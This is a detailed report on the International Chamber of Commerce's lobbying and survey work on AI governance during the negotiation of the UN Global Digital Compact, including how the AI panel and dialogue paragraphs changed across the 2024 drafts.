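# The International Chamber of Commerce's input on AI to the UN Global Digital Compact

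## The Global Digital Compact and the ICC's place in the negotiations

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement among United Nations (UN) member states on how to cooperate on digital technology. Its topics include internet access, data, human rights online and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). World leaders adopted it by consensus in New York on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Its main commitments on AI are a scientific panel and a recurring global dialogue on governance, both of which the UN General Assembly set up later. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a private organisation that represents business at the UN, collected companies' views while the compact was being developed and passed them to the diplomats leading the process. It wanted governments to share the governance of digital technology with business and other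 groups, and to use existing forums before creating new UN bodies.

The compact is part of a General Assembly resolution. No state has to ratify it, and no court can enforce it against a state or a company. It has a more concrete effect on the UN itself, because once states agree in such a text that a new panel should exist, the UN has a mandate to create one. This gave outside groups a reason to care about the compact's wording.

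### From a proposal to a negotiation

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed the compact in September 2021 in a report called *Our Common Agenda*. He suggested seven issues for it, including connecting everyone to the internet and promoting the regulation of AI. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, an online tracker of the process, begins its history with a 2019 report by a UN panel on digital cooperation and a 2020 road map from Guterres. In the 2021 proposal, Guterres imagined the UN, governments, the private sector and civil society agreeing on the compact through "a multi-stakeholder digital technology track". Read literally, that would have made companies parties to the agreement, which did not happen.

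In the first stage, which was open to almost anyone, the office of Guterres's technology envoy took written submissions until 30 April 2023. The ICC sent a paper dated August 2022 and followed it with a survey of its network in early 2023. Meanwhile the UN ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda, Anna Karin Eneström and Claver Gatete, ran the intergovernmental side. Between March and June 2023 they held eight thematic sessions, or "deep-dives", one of them on AI and other emerging technologies. Eneström and Gatete (2023) asked member states to pass the invitation on to domestic stakeholders (the UN's word for any groups with an interest in the subject), who could register on a UN web page. In the programme for ITU's *Global Digital Compact Informal Roundtable discussions*, held at a forum of the UN's telecommunications agency, the private sector and the technical community shared a slot of only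 45 minutes.

Guterres published his own version in May 2023 in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). He wrote that governments were "constantly lagging behind" in regulating digital technologies because private companies develop them, and that neither states nor industry could fix this alone. He proposed, among other things, a high-level advisory body for AI and an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the compact. The forum would have been a new venue, but several respondents to the ICC's survey had just asked the UN to strengthen existing ones instead.

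That September, Eneström and Gatete summed up the year's consultations and recorded both sides of this argument. They wrote that the compact "should not duplicate existing forums and processes", but that they had also heard a need to find and fill gaps in how the UN handles new technology. Nearly everyone could agree with both points, but neither settled whether AI was one of those gaps.

On 10 October 2023 the Assembly's president appointed Eneström and Chola Milambo, the ambassador of Zambia, as co-facilitators for the negotiation itself. In a letter of 15 December (United Nations, 2023), they promised consultations with member states "as well as relevant stakeholders". They also wrote that the compact would join the Pact for the Future "if intergovernmentally agreed", which left the decision to governments.

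### Two ways of making policy

That wording reflects two models of governance. In the multistakeholder model, governments, business, civil society, academics and technical experts take part in making policy. The usual example is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN-convened meeting open to all these groups. It grew out of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in two rounds in 2003 and 2005, and first met in 2006. At the IGF, a minister and a company lawyer can share information "on an equal footing", as the International Chamber of Commerce's *Internet policy* puts it. They can do so partly because participants don't negotiate binding text, so governments have little to protect.

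Only states negotiate and decide in an intergovernmental body, though they may hear others. In a General Assembly negotiation, the diplomats chairing the talks circulate a draft, delegations propose changes, and the chairs revise the text until enough governments accept it. A business group can submit wording, speak at a separate session or talk to friendly delegations, but its wording gets into the text only if a government takes it up or the chairs include it.

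The compact was an intergovernmental negotiation with some multistakeholder features. Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, told the session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023) that the compact was "negotiated by governments" but open to participation by the private sector, among others. The draft of 26 June 2024, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), listed "multi-stakeholder" among its principles. That principle gave business and other stakeholders "roles and responsibilities" in the digital future, but no share in the decision.

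The ICC bases its case for the multistakeholder model on expertise. *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (2024), its submission to a UN commission, argues that policies made jointly by governments, companies, civil society and technical experts cope better with complex problems. The argument has some merit, since companies build most of the systems in question and, as Guterres conceded in his brief, very few public institutions can compete with them for skilled people. Guterres, however, saw this as a reason to build up public institutions.

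The ICC also has an interest in where policy is discussed. Because it has no vote, it gains standing when a question moves from a forum where states decide to one where everyone can take part in the discussion. It would have reason to prefer the open forum even if the resulting policy were no better, so its preference is weak evidence that the policy is better.

### The ICC and its seat at the General Assembly

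The ICC was founded in 1919 and describes itself as the institutional representative of over 45 million businesses in more than 170 countries. Its way of counting has evidently changed, since it claimed "over 6 million members in more than 100 countries" in a paper for the 2017 UN climate talks. The businesses it says it represents did not each approve its positions on AI.

The ICC's network includes companies, national chapters, local chambers of commerce and other business associations from many industries, whereas a trade association usually lobbies for one. When the ICC surveyed this network about the compact, 14% of responses came from information technology and 17% each from consultancy and legal services, according to its *Global Digital Compact ICC Business Survey Consolidated Report* (2023). The ICC can therefore claim more breadth than a technology lobby, but its positions also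 have to suit banks, law firms and farm businesses that mostly use AI rather than build it.

Since 2016 the ICC has also had observer status at the General Assembly, which other business groups lack. France first requested this on its behalf in August 2012. The Assembly postponed a decision twice, the sponsors then stopped pursuing the request, and France revived it in September 2016. According to the legal committee's summary in the United Nations' *Observer status for the International Chamber of Commerce in the General Assembly*, a number of delegations objected that the ICC did not meet the criteria for observers set by a 1994 decision because it is not intergovernmental.

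France addressed the objection by adding paragraphs that stressed the ICC's "unique importance" and left the criteria unchanged. The committee then approved the text without a vote. Venezuela and Russia accepted this but insisted that it set no precedent, according to the United Nations' *As Seventy-First Session Concludes, Sixth Committee Upholds Tradition*. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 13 December 2016. Ten years later, the International Chamber of Commerce's *A seat for business at the UN General Assembly* still describes the ICC as the only private sector organisation admitted.

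The UN General Assembly's resolution *Observer status for the International Chamber of Commerce in the General Assembly* (2016) invites the ICC to take part in the Assembly's sessions and work "in the capacity of observer", and specifies little more. The United Nations' *About Permanent Observers* explains that permanent observers have free access to most meetings and documents, and that their status rests on practice, since the UN Charter has no provisions for it. As an observer, the ICC can also speak when a meeting's rules allow. It cannot vote, because the Charter gives votes only to member states, and it cannot block a consensus.

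Some descriptions of the new status blurred this limit. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) announced in *ICC granted UN Observer Status* (2016) that business would have a "direct voice in the UN system", which is fair. Social Watch's *World's largest business association gets direct voice in UN decision making* overstates the ICC's role by extending that voice to decision making. Observer status did, however, outrank the ICC's earlier consultative status as a non-governmental organisation at the UN's Economic and Social Council, which the ICC gave up in July 2017 because it no longer needed it.

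### The "focal point" claim

The ICC does its UN internet work through a project called Business Action to Support the Information Society (ICC BASIS). It founded BASIS in 2006 to continue the work of a committee that had coordinated business at both rounds of the World Summit on the Information Society. BASIS's members are large and small companies and business associations. A separate ICC commission of digital policy specialists drafts the positions, and BASIS presents them at UN meetings. BASIS has attended every Internet Governance Forum (IGF), and the ICC has taken part in the IGF's advisory group and leadership panel.

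In its 2024 submission, the ICC wrote that BASIS is "recognised as the de facto focal point" for global business coordination on internet and digital policy "in the post-WSIS activities". The ICC's website has the same sentence. The sentence does not specify who recognises BASIS, and "de facto" means that the role rests on habit rather than an appointment. In the 2017 climate paper, the ICC called itself the "global Focal Point" for business in the UN climate convention, without "de facto". The 2024 submission has a UN cover page with a disclaimer that the views are the contributor's own.

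The claim covers the follow-up to WSIS, including the IGF, where the ICC's long attendance makes it plausible. The compact was a separate process, and no known UN document made the ICC, or ICC BASIS, the focal point for business in it. The ICC's own submission, written two months after the compact's adoption, discusses the compact without claiming that role. The process did not need a focal point, because stakeholders signed up individually through registration links. By April 2024 the co-facilitators had received over 550 inputs representing over 6,000 entities, according to their letter (United Nations, 2024).

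Other business groups spoke for themselves. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, addressed the stakeholder session of 24 April 2024 and called the first draft "a good start" (CCIA, 2024). The United States Council for International Business (USCIB), the ICC's American affiliate, spoke under its own name on 21 May. According to Future Media News' *Africa's Private Sector Review of the Global Digital Compact* (2024), the UN's Economic Commission for Africa held a separate online consultation for African companies, working with an industry alliance called AfICTA rather than with the ICC.

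The ICC did have the power to convene. According to USCIB, it organised its own consultation on the compact on 20 May 2024, and both co-facilitators attended. That was a good deal of access in the middle of a negotiation between states. It shows that the co-facilitators took the ICC seriously as a gathering point for business, though not that they treated it as the only one.

### What changed when the states began to negotiate

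In 2023 states and stakeholders could join the same thematic sessions, but in February 2024 the co-facilitators held separate meetings for them. States and observers met on 12 February, and stakeholders had an online session the next day. According to the notice in eTrade for all's *Global Digital Compact*, stakeholders could follow the first meeting on UN Web TV. The same split followed on 29 February and 1 March, and written input for the first draft closed on 8 March. The phrase "Member States and observers" appears to cover the ICC, which would have put it in the states' meetings, ahead of every other business group. The wording does not show whether the ICC spoke there.

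The first draft came out on 1 April. Earlier in the year, a UN representative had told an Internet Governance Forum consultation that the draft's release would begin the "intergovernmental phase", with readings by member states. For everyone else, the co-facilitators planned "periodic meetings to update interested stakeholders", as quoted in IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024). These meetings offered stakeholders a much smaller role than the deep-dives did.

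The meetings were somewhat better than the phrase suggests, because stakeholders could respond. They commented on the first draft in April and on its revision in May, and CCIA (2024) commented on the third revision on 22 August, a month before adoption. But governments were negotiating the text elsewhere, and stakeholders could change it only through the co-facilitators or a sympathetic delegation. On the day of adoption, CCIA (2024) described the compact as the product of "intergovernmental negotiations, supported by consultations with industry and civil society". In a statement issued the same day, *ICC welcomes UN Pact for the Future* (2024), the International Chamber of Commerce called the Pact a "chance to forge new models of engagement with business" in the headline.

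## What the ICC asked for on AI in 2022 and 2023

The ICC made its first requests in ICC BASIS's *Input to the Global Digital Compact* (2022), an eight-page paper it submitted that October. It commented on five of the seven issues Guterres had suggested, including AI, and skipped the two on misleading content and "digital commons". On AI, it restated principles that a group of governments had already agreed on, asked the UN to help spread them, and proposed almost nothing of its own.

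### The OECD principles and the 2022 submission

The principles come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries. It adopted them in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. They are non-binding, and countries outside the OECD can sign up to them. According to the ICC's *Overarching Narrative on AI Annex 1* (2024), 47 countries had endorsed them by September 2024. The OECD wrote five of them mainly for "AI actors", roughly the organisations and people who build or operate AI systems:

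- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the law, human rights, privacy and labour rights, and build in safeguards such as the option of a human decision.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
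- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly throughout their lifetime, even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep track of data and decisions and manage risks continuously.
- Accountability: AI actors answer for how their systems work and for following the other principles, according to their role.

Four of the five duties depend on the context and on the "state of art". This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves companies a lot of room to decide what they must do.

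The ICC also restated the OECD's five recommendations to governments. Governments should fund AI research and open datasets, and support ways of sharing data safely. They should let developers test systems in controlled environments and adapt regulations to encourage innovation and competition. They should train workers and help those who lose their jobs to AI. They should also cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and comparable ways of measuring AI development.

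The ICC's two-sentence request for the compact asked states to "recognize ongoing work on establishing common principles for trustworthy AI", such as the OECD's, which the G20 group of large economies had endorsed. It also asked them to promote further uptake of such principles and cooperate in implementing them. ICC BASIS proposed no UN body for AI and no new rule. Under a separate heading on governance, it asked states to commit to renewing the IGF's mandate in 2025.

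These requests were modest, but they would have given the UN the role of promoting AI standards written elsewhere. Wider uptake of the OECD principles would have meant fewer conflicting demands on companies that already followed them, but governments that had not helped write the principles would have been endorsing a text written by others.

The scientific panel and the global dialogue only became part of the negotiation with the 2024 drafts, so the 2022 submission can't be read as opposition to either.

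### What the member survey found

The ICC then surveyed its network online from 15 February to 17 March 2023 to find evidence to support its paper, and reported the results in April. Respondents ranked Guterres's seven issues by priority. For each issue, they also chose between several answers: it was well formulated and the compact should address it, it was important but needed other wording, the compact should not address it, or they had no opinion. They then responded to statements about what the compact should do.

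| What the ICC asked about AI | Result | People this implies (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank seven issues by priority | 1.1% put AI regulation first; it came last overall | 1 of 91 |
| Is "promote regulation of artificial intelligence" a well-formulated issue that the compact should address? | 68.37% yes | 67 of 98 |
| | 14.29% wanted other wording | 14 of 98 |
| | 5.1% wanted it left out | 5 of 98 |
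| Should the compact avoid regulating AI, or calling for UN processes to regulate it? | 62% yes | 56 to 61 |
| Should the compact recognise existing principles and promote their uptake? | 90% yes | 82 to 89 |

Two of these results seem to conflict. About two-thirds of respondents approved of an issue called "promote regulation of artificial intelligence", yet nearly as many didn't want the compact to regulate AI or start a UN process to regulate it. The shares add up to 130%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them gave both answers.

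Those people could have been consistent, since a company can want governments to regulate AI at home, along similar lines, without wanting the UN to write the rules. The 90% who favoured promoting existing principles fit this reading, and so do some of the comments. Some who wanted other wording preferred guidelines to "statutory rules", and others asked for a proportionate approach based on risk. Some respondents may also have ticked "well formulated" without thinking much about the word "regulation". The published results don't show which explanation is right.

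The few who wanted AI left out gave fuller reasons. They argued that promoting regulation for its own sake was sometimes meaningless and sometimes harmful, because premature rules could stunt a new technology. They thought the OECD principles already provided an effective framework and that the UN should work on related issues such as human rights, dignity and sustainable development.

The ranking measures relative priority, so a business can rank AI regulation seventh out of seven and still want the compact to cover it. Almost half the respondents ranked connecting everyone to the internet first.

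The International Chamber of Commerce blurred this difference in its executive summary, which reported "little support" for the compact to discuss the regulation of AI. The summary reported "significant support" for human rights online, although the same share, 68.37%, had called that issue well formulated. Misleading content, which the summary also listed as having little support, scored 72.45% on this question, compared with 63.2% for internet access. The summary describes the ranking fairly but is wrong about whether respondents wanted the compact to address AI at all.

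### How much the survey can prove

The ICC's report does not give the number of respondents, but it can be inferred from the percentages. The regional shares of 43.4%, 18.2%, 13.1%, 12.1%, 8.1% and 5.1% match 43, 18, 13, 12, 8 and 5 people out of 99, and no smaller total produces all six figures. The shares in the ranking fit a total of 91 people, since 45 of 91 is 49.5%, 28 is 30.8% and 1 is 1.1%. So the 1.1% who put AI regulation first was almost certainly one person.

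*Global Digital Economy Commission Meeting* (2023), the ICC's slides from a December meeting, supports this estimate with a count of "95+ responses" from more than 38 countries. That is very few responses for a worldwide business organisation, and the ICC didn't say how many recipients the questionnaire had.

The mix of respondents was also unusual, with half of the answers coming from consulting firms (32%) and law firms (18%). Businesses and business associations accounted for 36%, and the rest came from chambers of commerce and the ICC's national chapters. (The breakdown by industry shows fewer consultants, presumably because some chose another sector.) Consulting and law firms are businesses too, and some earn money from regulation, so it isn't clear which way they skewed the results. But their answers can't be taken as the views of the manufacturers, banks and farms that the ICC also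 represents.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The statement on recognising and spreading common principles for AI, which 90% supported, nearly copies the request in the 2022 submission. The same is true of statements on connectivity, data and the internet, which drew between 90% and 96% support. The questionnaire, the ICC's *Survey Global Digital Compact* (2023), linked to the submission and introduced a statement on connectivity with "How important is it that", which encourages agreement. Respondents were therefore mostly endorsing positions that the ICC had already sent to the UN.

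The question about UN regulation has no counterpart in the submission, and it divided respondents much more. That probably makes its result the most informative one on AI in the survey, but 62% of fewer than a hundred self-selected respondents is weak evidence of what businesses worldwide think.

The ICC treated the survey partly as advocacy. In its December slides, it listed the survey among the results of a campaign on the compact, along with eight contributions to the UN's thematic deep-dives. ICC Sweden, a national chapter, had been open about this aim. In its *Input to the Global ICC Survey on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2023), the chapter worried that delegations were portraying business as the "main antagonist" and urged the ICC to shape the narrative around the process.

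### The case against new bodies

The preference for existing forums is older than the compact. In 2019 the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres had set up, proposed several new arrangements, including a broad alliance to share digital tools and data. In ICC BASIS's *Response to the report of the UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the ICC supported more cooperation among existing organisations, but "not the creation of new entities" to bring it about. Its reasoning there and in the 2022 submission comes down to this:

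1. Existing forums already do the work.
2. New bodies would duplicate them, which would confuse participants and draw time and money away from projects that are going well.
3. Bodies in which only states decide lack the expertise of companies and technical specialists, so their rules are more likely to have unintended consequences.
4. Therefore the UN should strengthen existing forums and open them up, rather than create new ones.

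In 2019, the claim that existing forums were already handling digital issues was weak for AI. ICC BASIS named six examples, but four of them dealt with broadband, cybersecurity or terrorist content, and only the OECD had produced principles on AI. The UN panel had also proposed audits and certification for AI systems and a rule against delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. The ICC didn't respond to either proposal, but asked governments to consult stakeholders and check whether existing regulation was enough, and pointed to the OECD principles.

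The claim became stronger over the next five years because governments started new AI initiatives. The G7 group of wealthy democracies wrote a code of conduct for AI developers, and the United Kingdom held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, which commissioned a scientific report on the most advanced systems. A UN scientific panel's work could well overlap with that report. But each of these initiatives was once a new venue too, so it is awkward to cite them as an argument against creating another.

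The ICC's point about expertise is a reason to include companies and specialists in any body that makes AI policy, but it doesn't support the ICC's broader conclusion, because a new body could include them just as well as an existing one. The ICC was also more flexible than its phrase about new entities suggests. It welcomed a plan to add functions to the IGF, such as a "policy incubator", and mainly asked who would pay for them.

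### The countries outside the existing forums

The most serious objection to relying on existing forums is that most countries don't belong to them. The usual figures come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres set up in October 2023. The body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, two ministerial statements, and the declarations from the safety summits in Bletchley and Seoul. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of them.

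The excluded countries include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of 23 in Eastern Europe is excluded, and none of the 29 in the Western group. For most African governments, using existing forums would have meant following decisions they had no part in making.

The choice of initiatives affects these numbers somewhat. The advisory body also reported that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, but one of these was a statement by G7 ministers, so seven was the highest possible number. Dropping that statement would not change the figure of 118, because every G7 country also belongs to the other six. The count excludes regional initiatives and UN texts. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus. Counting it would have included every member state,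 which helps the case for working through the UN.

The advisory body accepted part of the ICC's diagnosis. It wrote that there was "no shortage of documents and dialogues" on AI governance, and it also worried about incompatible regimes. But it concluded that the patchwork of partial groups needed something global to connect it. To limit duplication, it proposed that a new dialogue meet alongside existing UN meetings. In its press release, the UN called the proposals "light institutional mechanisms to complement existing efforts".

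The IGF, the ICC's preferred forum, is open to every country and was not among the seven. But in 2019 ICC BASIS itself wrote that participants from developing countries face "considerable financial barriers" to attending IGF meetings, and that few people outside internet governance know about the forum. It asked for more stable funding. The IGF also doesn't negotiate agreements, so attending it gives a government no say over texts like the OECD principles.

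The ICC's later papers treat exclusion mainly as a lack of access to technology. *Achieving inclusive AI* (2025) promotes "practical, market-driven solutions" that would let all regions benefit from AI. On its AI web page, the ICC lists what many developing countries lack, including infrastructure, data and skills, and warns that growing inequality could lead to "top-down responses" such as forced technology transfers. Better access would help these countries, but it wouldn't give their governments a say in the principles that others write, and the ICC has no clear answer to that part of the objection.

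Nearly three-quarters of the respondents to the ICC's survey were from Asia-Pacific, Africa or South America, with 12% from India alone. The ICC didn't publish the AI answers by region. If those answers had shown that businesses in these regions also rejected UN regulation of AI, the ICC could have argued that its position wasn't just a rich-country preference.

### The four pillars

At the end of 2023 the ICC still had no general position on AI. The December slides list "Create overarching ICC narrative and positions" and coordinating industry's response to the UN advisory body as options for future work. Of the ten national committees the ICC had asked about AI, eight were interested in security and five in global governance.

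The ICC published its narrative on AI in September 2024, the same month as the compact. The web version, *Business considerations for the trustworthy, responsible and ethical development of AI* (2025), describes AI governance as resting on four pillars: principles and codes of conduct, regulation, technical standards, and self-regulation by industry.

The OECD principles are still the main example under the first pillar. The section on regulation goes further than the 2022 submission. The ICC supports rules that distinguish between high and low risk, and it accepts "a requirement" for measures such as human oversight, risk management, record keeping and technical documentation for high-risk systems. Some respondents to the 2023 survey had wanted guidelines instead of statutes. By 2024 the EU had passed its AI Act and other countries were preparing laws, so the ICC had more reason to try to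 shape regulation than to oppose it.

Technical standards are meant to help companies comply with different countries' laws. If several countries require a risk management system, a company could use one international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems, as a basis for complying in all of them, provided that regulators accept the standard.

The evidence for self-regulation is weaker. The ICC presents case studies from member companies and others as proof that voluntary approaches work. Orange, a French telecoms company, describes an ethics council with 11 outside members, and Google describes an internal event that produced over 2,600 conversations testing the safety of its language models. These accounts show that the companies set up procedures, but they contain no comparison with companies that didn't and little about whether the procedures prevented harm. The ICC concedes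 that, because such commitments are voluntary, companies need to be open about their progress if they want public trust.

In the narrative, the ICC also called for international work to monitor and respond to "globally significant safety and security risks", building on the AI safety summits. The first summit gathered 27 governments, the EU and the UN, so the ICC was willing to build on a recent and fairly exclusive forum when it found the work useful. It included the UN mainly under principles, where it cited a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024. In the annex, the ICC called that resolution "a solid basis for future UN work on AI" but did not specify what that work should be.

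## How the AI panel and dialogue changed between the drafts of 2024

The zero draft of 1 April 2024 proposed both the scientific panel and the global dialogue, and both remained in the compact that leaders adopted that September. In between, the co-facilitators rewrote the two proposals several times, mainly changing the panel's tasks and whether companies and other non-state groups could join the dialogue.

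In paragraph 49 of the zero draft, the co-facilitators proposed an International Scientific Panel on AI that would report every six months and "provide early warning" when necessary. It would also help develop shared definitions and common methods for assessing AI. The dialogue would meet every year and bring together experts from companies, universities, civil society, the technical community and government AI safety institutes. The draft also included a global AI fund with a target of $100 million.

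| Text | Panel | Dialogue | Who takes part in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April, paragraph 49 | AI only; reports every six months; supports common methods and definitions | Annual global dialogue | Experts from government, business and other groups |
| Rev.1, 15 May, paragraph 53 | AI and emerging technologies; adds mitigation measures; no reporting schedule | Annual International Contact Group on AI Governance | Government experts, with outside support from others |
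| Rev.2, 26 June, paragraph 54 | AI only; annual reports; no work on common methods, definitions or mitigation measures | Annual global dialogue | Member states, with input from others |
| Rev.3, 11 July, paragraph 55 | AI only; assesses impacts, risks and opportunities; no reporting schedule | Global dialogue, no set frequency | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Adopted text, 22 September, paragraph 56 | As in Rev.3 | As in Rev.3 | As in Rev.3 |

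### The panel's tasks

In Rev.1, the co-facilitators extended the panel's scope to "AI and Emerging Technologies", which could have covered almost any new technology. They dropped the six-month schedule and the early warnings, but added "mitigation measures" to the things the panel would help develop. That would have moved the panel closer to making policy, since mitigation measures are steps governments or companies are supposed to take to address a risk.

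The co-facilitators reversed most of this in Rev.2, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact rev2*. The panel would now cover only AI, publish annual reports and help identify "knowledge gaps". It would not help develop common methods, definitions or mitigation measures. They also replaced "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding" in the goals for AI, as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) pointed out. The new goal is easier to meet, because a panel can improve understanding without its members agreeing.

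The next draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), left out the annual reports and added opportunities to the impacts and risks that the panel would assess. It also placed the panel and the dialogue "within the United Nations", whereas the earlier drafts had put the panel "under the auspices of the UN". The new phrase suggests a closer tie to the UN, although the drafts don't explain the difference.

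### Who could join the dialogue

Rev.1 was worse for business than the draft of six weeks earlier, which had made companies full participants in the dialogue. It renamed the dialogue a contact group, which would consist of "expert representatives of government". Everyone else would support the group's work from outside, for example through ITU's annual AI for Good summit.

Rev.2 restored the name "Global Dialogue" but changed who took part. The new version "brings together Member States" and allows stakeholders to provide "inputs", so Digital Watch's description of the change as "reverting to the idea of a Global Dialogue" is only partly right. Companies were not included again until Rev.3.

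In the same draft, the co-facilitators made it clearer that states would write the rules for both mechanisms. The zero draft had asked for new co-facilitators to draft those rules "in consultation with relevant stakeholders". Under paragraph 56 of Rev.3, the new co-facilitators would draft them "through an intergovernmental process", supplemented by consultations. Business could take part in the dialogue, but governments would set the terms of its participation.

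The co-facilitators kept the proposed fund at $100 million in Rev.1 but removed the figure in Rev.2. They dropped the fund in Rev.3, which only invited Guterres to develop "innovative financing options". The adopted compact also asks him for financing options and doesn't set up a fund.

The description of the UN's own role in governing AI also changed, from "central" in the zero draft to "vital" in Rev.1, "critical" in Rev.2 and "important" in Rev.3. The adjectives seem to get steadily weaker, but Rev.3 also gave the UN a role in "shaping" AI governance, where the earlier drafts had mentioned only activities such as supporting, facilitating and enabling it.

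### The last drafts

Rev.3 was meant to be final. The co-facilitators sent it to governments on 12 July under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. The deadline was 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July, according to *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) reported that several objected, including the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the G77, a large coalition of developing countries.

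The objectors included rich countries and most of the developing world, and they may have had different complaints. Outsiders couldn't easily tell, because the co-facilitators hadn't officially published Rev.3. On 19 July, groups that had followed the process for two years protested in the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that they still had no public text. The DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the internet* describes the wider community as "entirely blind" to what states were disagreeing about. Stakeholders could still comment on Rev.3 at the session of 22 August, but by then they were relying on a leaked draft.

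Rev.4 followed on 27 August, with a deadline two days later. Alexander (2024) shared a copy on an internet governance mailing list and noted that "the new AI panel and annual dialogue remain". Another version came out on 6 September. An analyst who had written about Rev.4 called the differences between the two versions minor in an email exchange with Gatto (2024).

The adopted text of paragraph 56 is close to Rev.3. It adds "Independent" to the panel's official name and drops a clause under which the panel's work could inform the dialogue. The dialogue still has no set frequency and is to take place "in the margins" of existing UN meetings.

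### What the ICC and other business groups did

Timea Suto, the ICC's global digital policy lead, described its work on the drafts in a newsletter to members, *Digital policy developments in the second quarter of 2024* (Suto, 2024). According to Suto, the ICC took part in the UN's consultations and met diplomats individually in Geneva and New York. Suto also reported a "closed business roundtable" with the co-facilitators, probably the 20 May consultation that USCIB described. The ICC helped organise another round table for UN missions with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

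The ICC also sent written input on "both revisions" to the co-facilitators and to "like-minded diplomatic missions". The revisions may be Rev.1 and Rev.2, but Rev.2 came out on 26 June and the newsletter dates from the beginning of July, so the ICC would have had to respond within days. Suto may instead have counted the zero draft as one of the two.

No public copy of the ICC's input is known, nor is the text of any statement it made at the 2024 stakeholder sessions, so it is impossible to say what the ICC wanted changed in the paragraphs on the panel and the dialogue. The ICC is known to prefer existing forums, but an organisation with that preference could have asked for the panel's removal, a narrower mandate or seats for business.

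Other business groups published views, but only on their own behalf. At the ICC's meeting on 20 May, USCIB told the co-facilitators that it was concerned about the new language on data governance and AI. USCIB didn't specify in its summary which AI language it meant, though the contact group and the wider panel were both new in Rev.1. It also asked for stronger wording on multistakeholder participation and closer alignment with the UN's principles on business and human rights. At the official stakeholder session the next day, its vice president Cheryl Miller said Rev.1 was overall an improvement on the zero draft.

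In April CCIA, the technology industry association, warned against "creating a new bureaucracy", but it was commenting on the compact as a whole. It criticised the paragraphs on follow-up for duplication, and those paragraphs did not include the panel or the dialogue. On 21 June CCIA (2024) complained that a new draft was imminent and that not all stakeholders had received it.

CCIA addressed the AI panel and dialogue directly on 22 August. It recommended against new governance bodies that risked duplicating existing efforts, and asked the co-facilitators to define how the panel and dialogue would work with existing processes. It also wanted "a clear commitment to meaningful participation from stakeholders". By then, even CCIA, which disliked new bodies, was asking for conditions on these two and did not ask states to delete them.

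### The claim of "important changes"

In *Digital policy developments in the third quarter of 2024*, written for the ICC's next newsletter around the start of October, Suto (2024) said the ICC had stayed in close dialogue with governments and other partners during the negotiations, "achieving important changes in the GDC's approach to data, AI and multistakeholder Internet governance", but she didn't identify the changes.

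The ICC would have liked some of the changes. The narrower panel left common definitions and methods to organisations such as the OECD, whose principles the ICC had been promoting since at least 2019. Rev.3 opened the dialogue to business again, and the fund disappeared. The dialogue would also meet alongside existing UN events, which limits the cost of a new forum. But that idea was already in Rev.1, which came out five days before the ICC met the co-facilitators, so it can't have come from that meeting.

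Many governments had been asking for the same kind of restraint. When the co-facilitators presented the zero draft on 5 April, the United States said any recommendations for UN governance of AI should not duplicate existing work, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, also wanted to avoid duplication. The G77 and China wanted the UN to have a leading role in AI governance and called the draft's proposals a good basis, but they thought new mechanisms should fill gaps or complement existing arrangements, partly because the UN was short of money. These governments, which had votes, raised their objections more than six weeks before the ICC's meeting.

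One of the changes resembles a request from the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. Its *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), dated 31 May, argued that the section was entirely about AI and that the text should make this clear. Rev.2 limited the panel to AI four weeks later, and Rev.3 removed "emerging technologies" from the section's title. Even this request matches the changes only loosely, because the Internet Society had not commented on the panel itself.

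The changes on data were larger. In Rev.1 the co-facilitators proposed that the Assembly start work in its 2024–25 session on "a framework for international data governance", aiming for consensus on common standards and other matters by 2030. In Rev.2 they let the work start as late as the 2026–27 session and wrote of "arrangements" that "could include" such standards. Rev.3 replaced the Assembly's work with a working group that would hold a "multistakeholder dialogue" under an existing UN body, the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The adopted compact kept the working group.

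An existing UN body that is open to business and cannot make binding decisions is close to what the ICC generally prefers. In its August remarks, CCIA welcomed the "gradual, multistakeholder-led dialogue". But the Internet Society had also warned that the Rev.1 process risked duplicating existing work, and the zero draft had already named the same commission as one of two bodies that should organise a process on data standards. The co-facilitators could therefore have returned to their own earlier idea without the ICC's influence.

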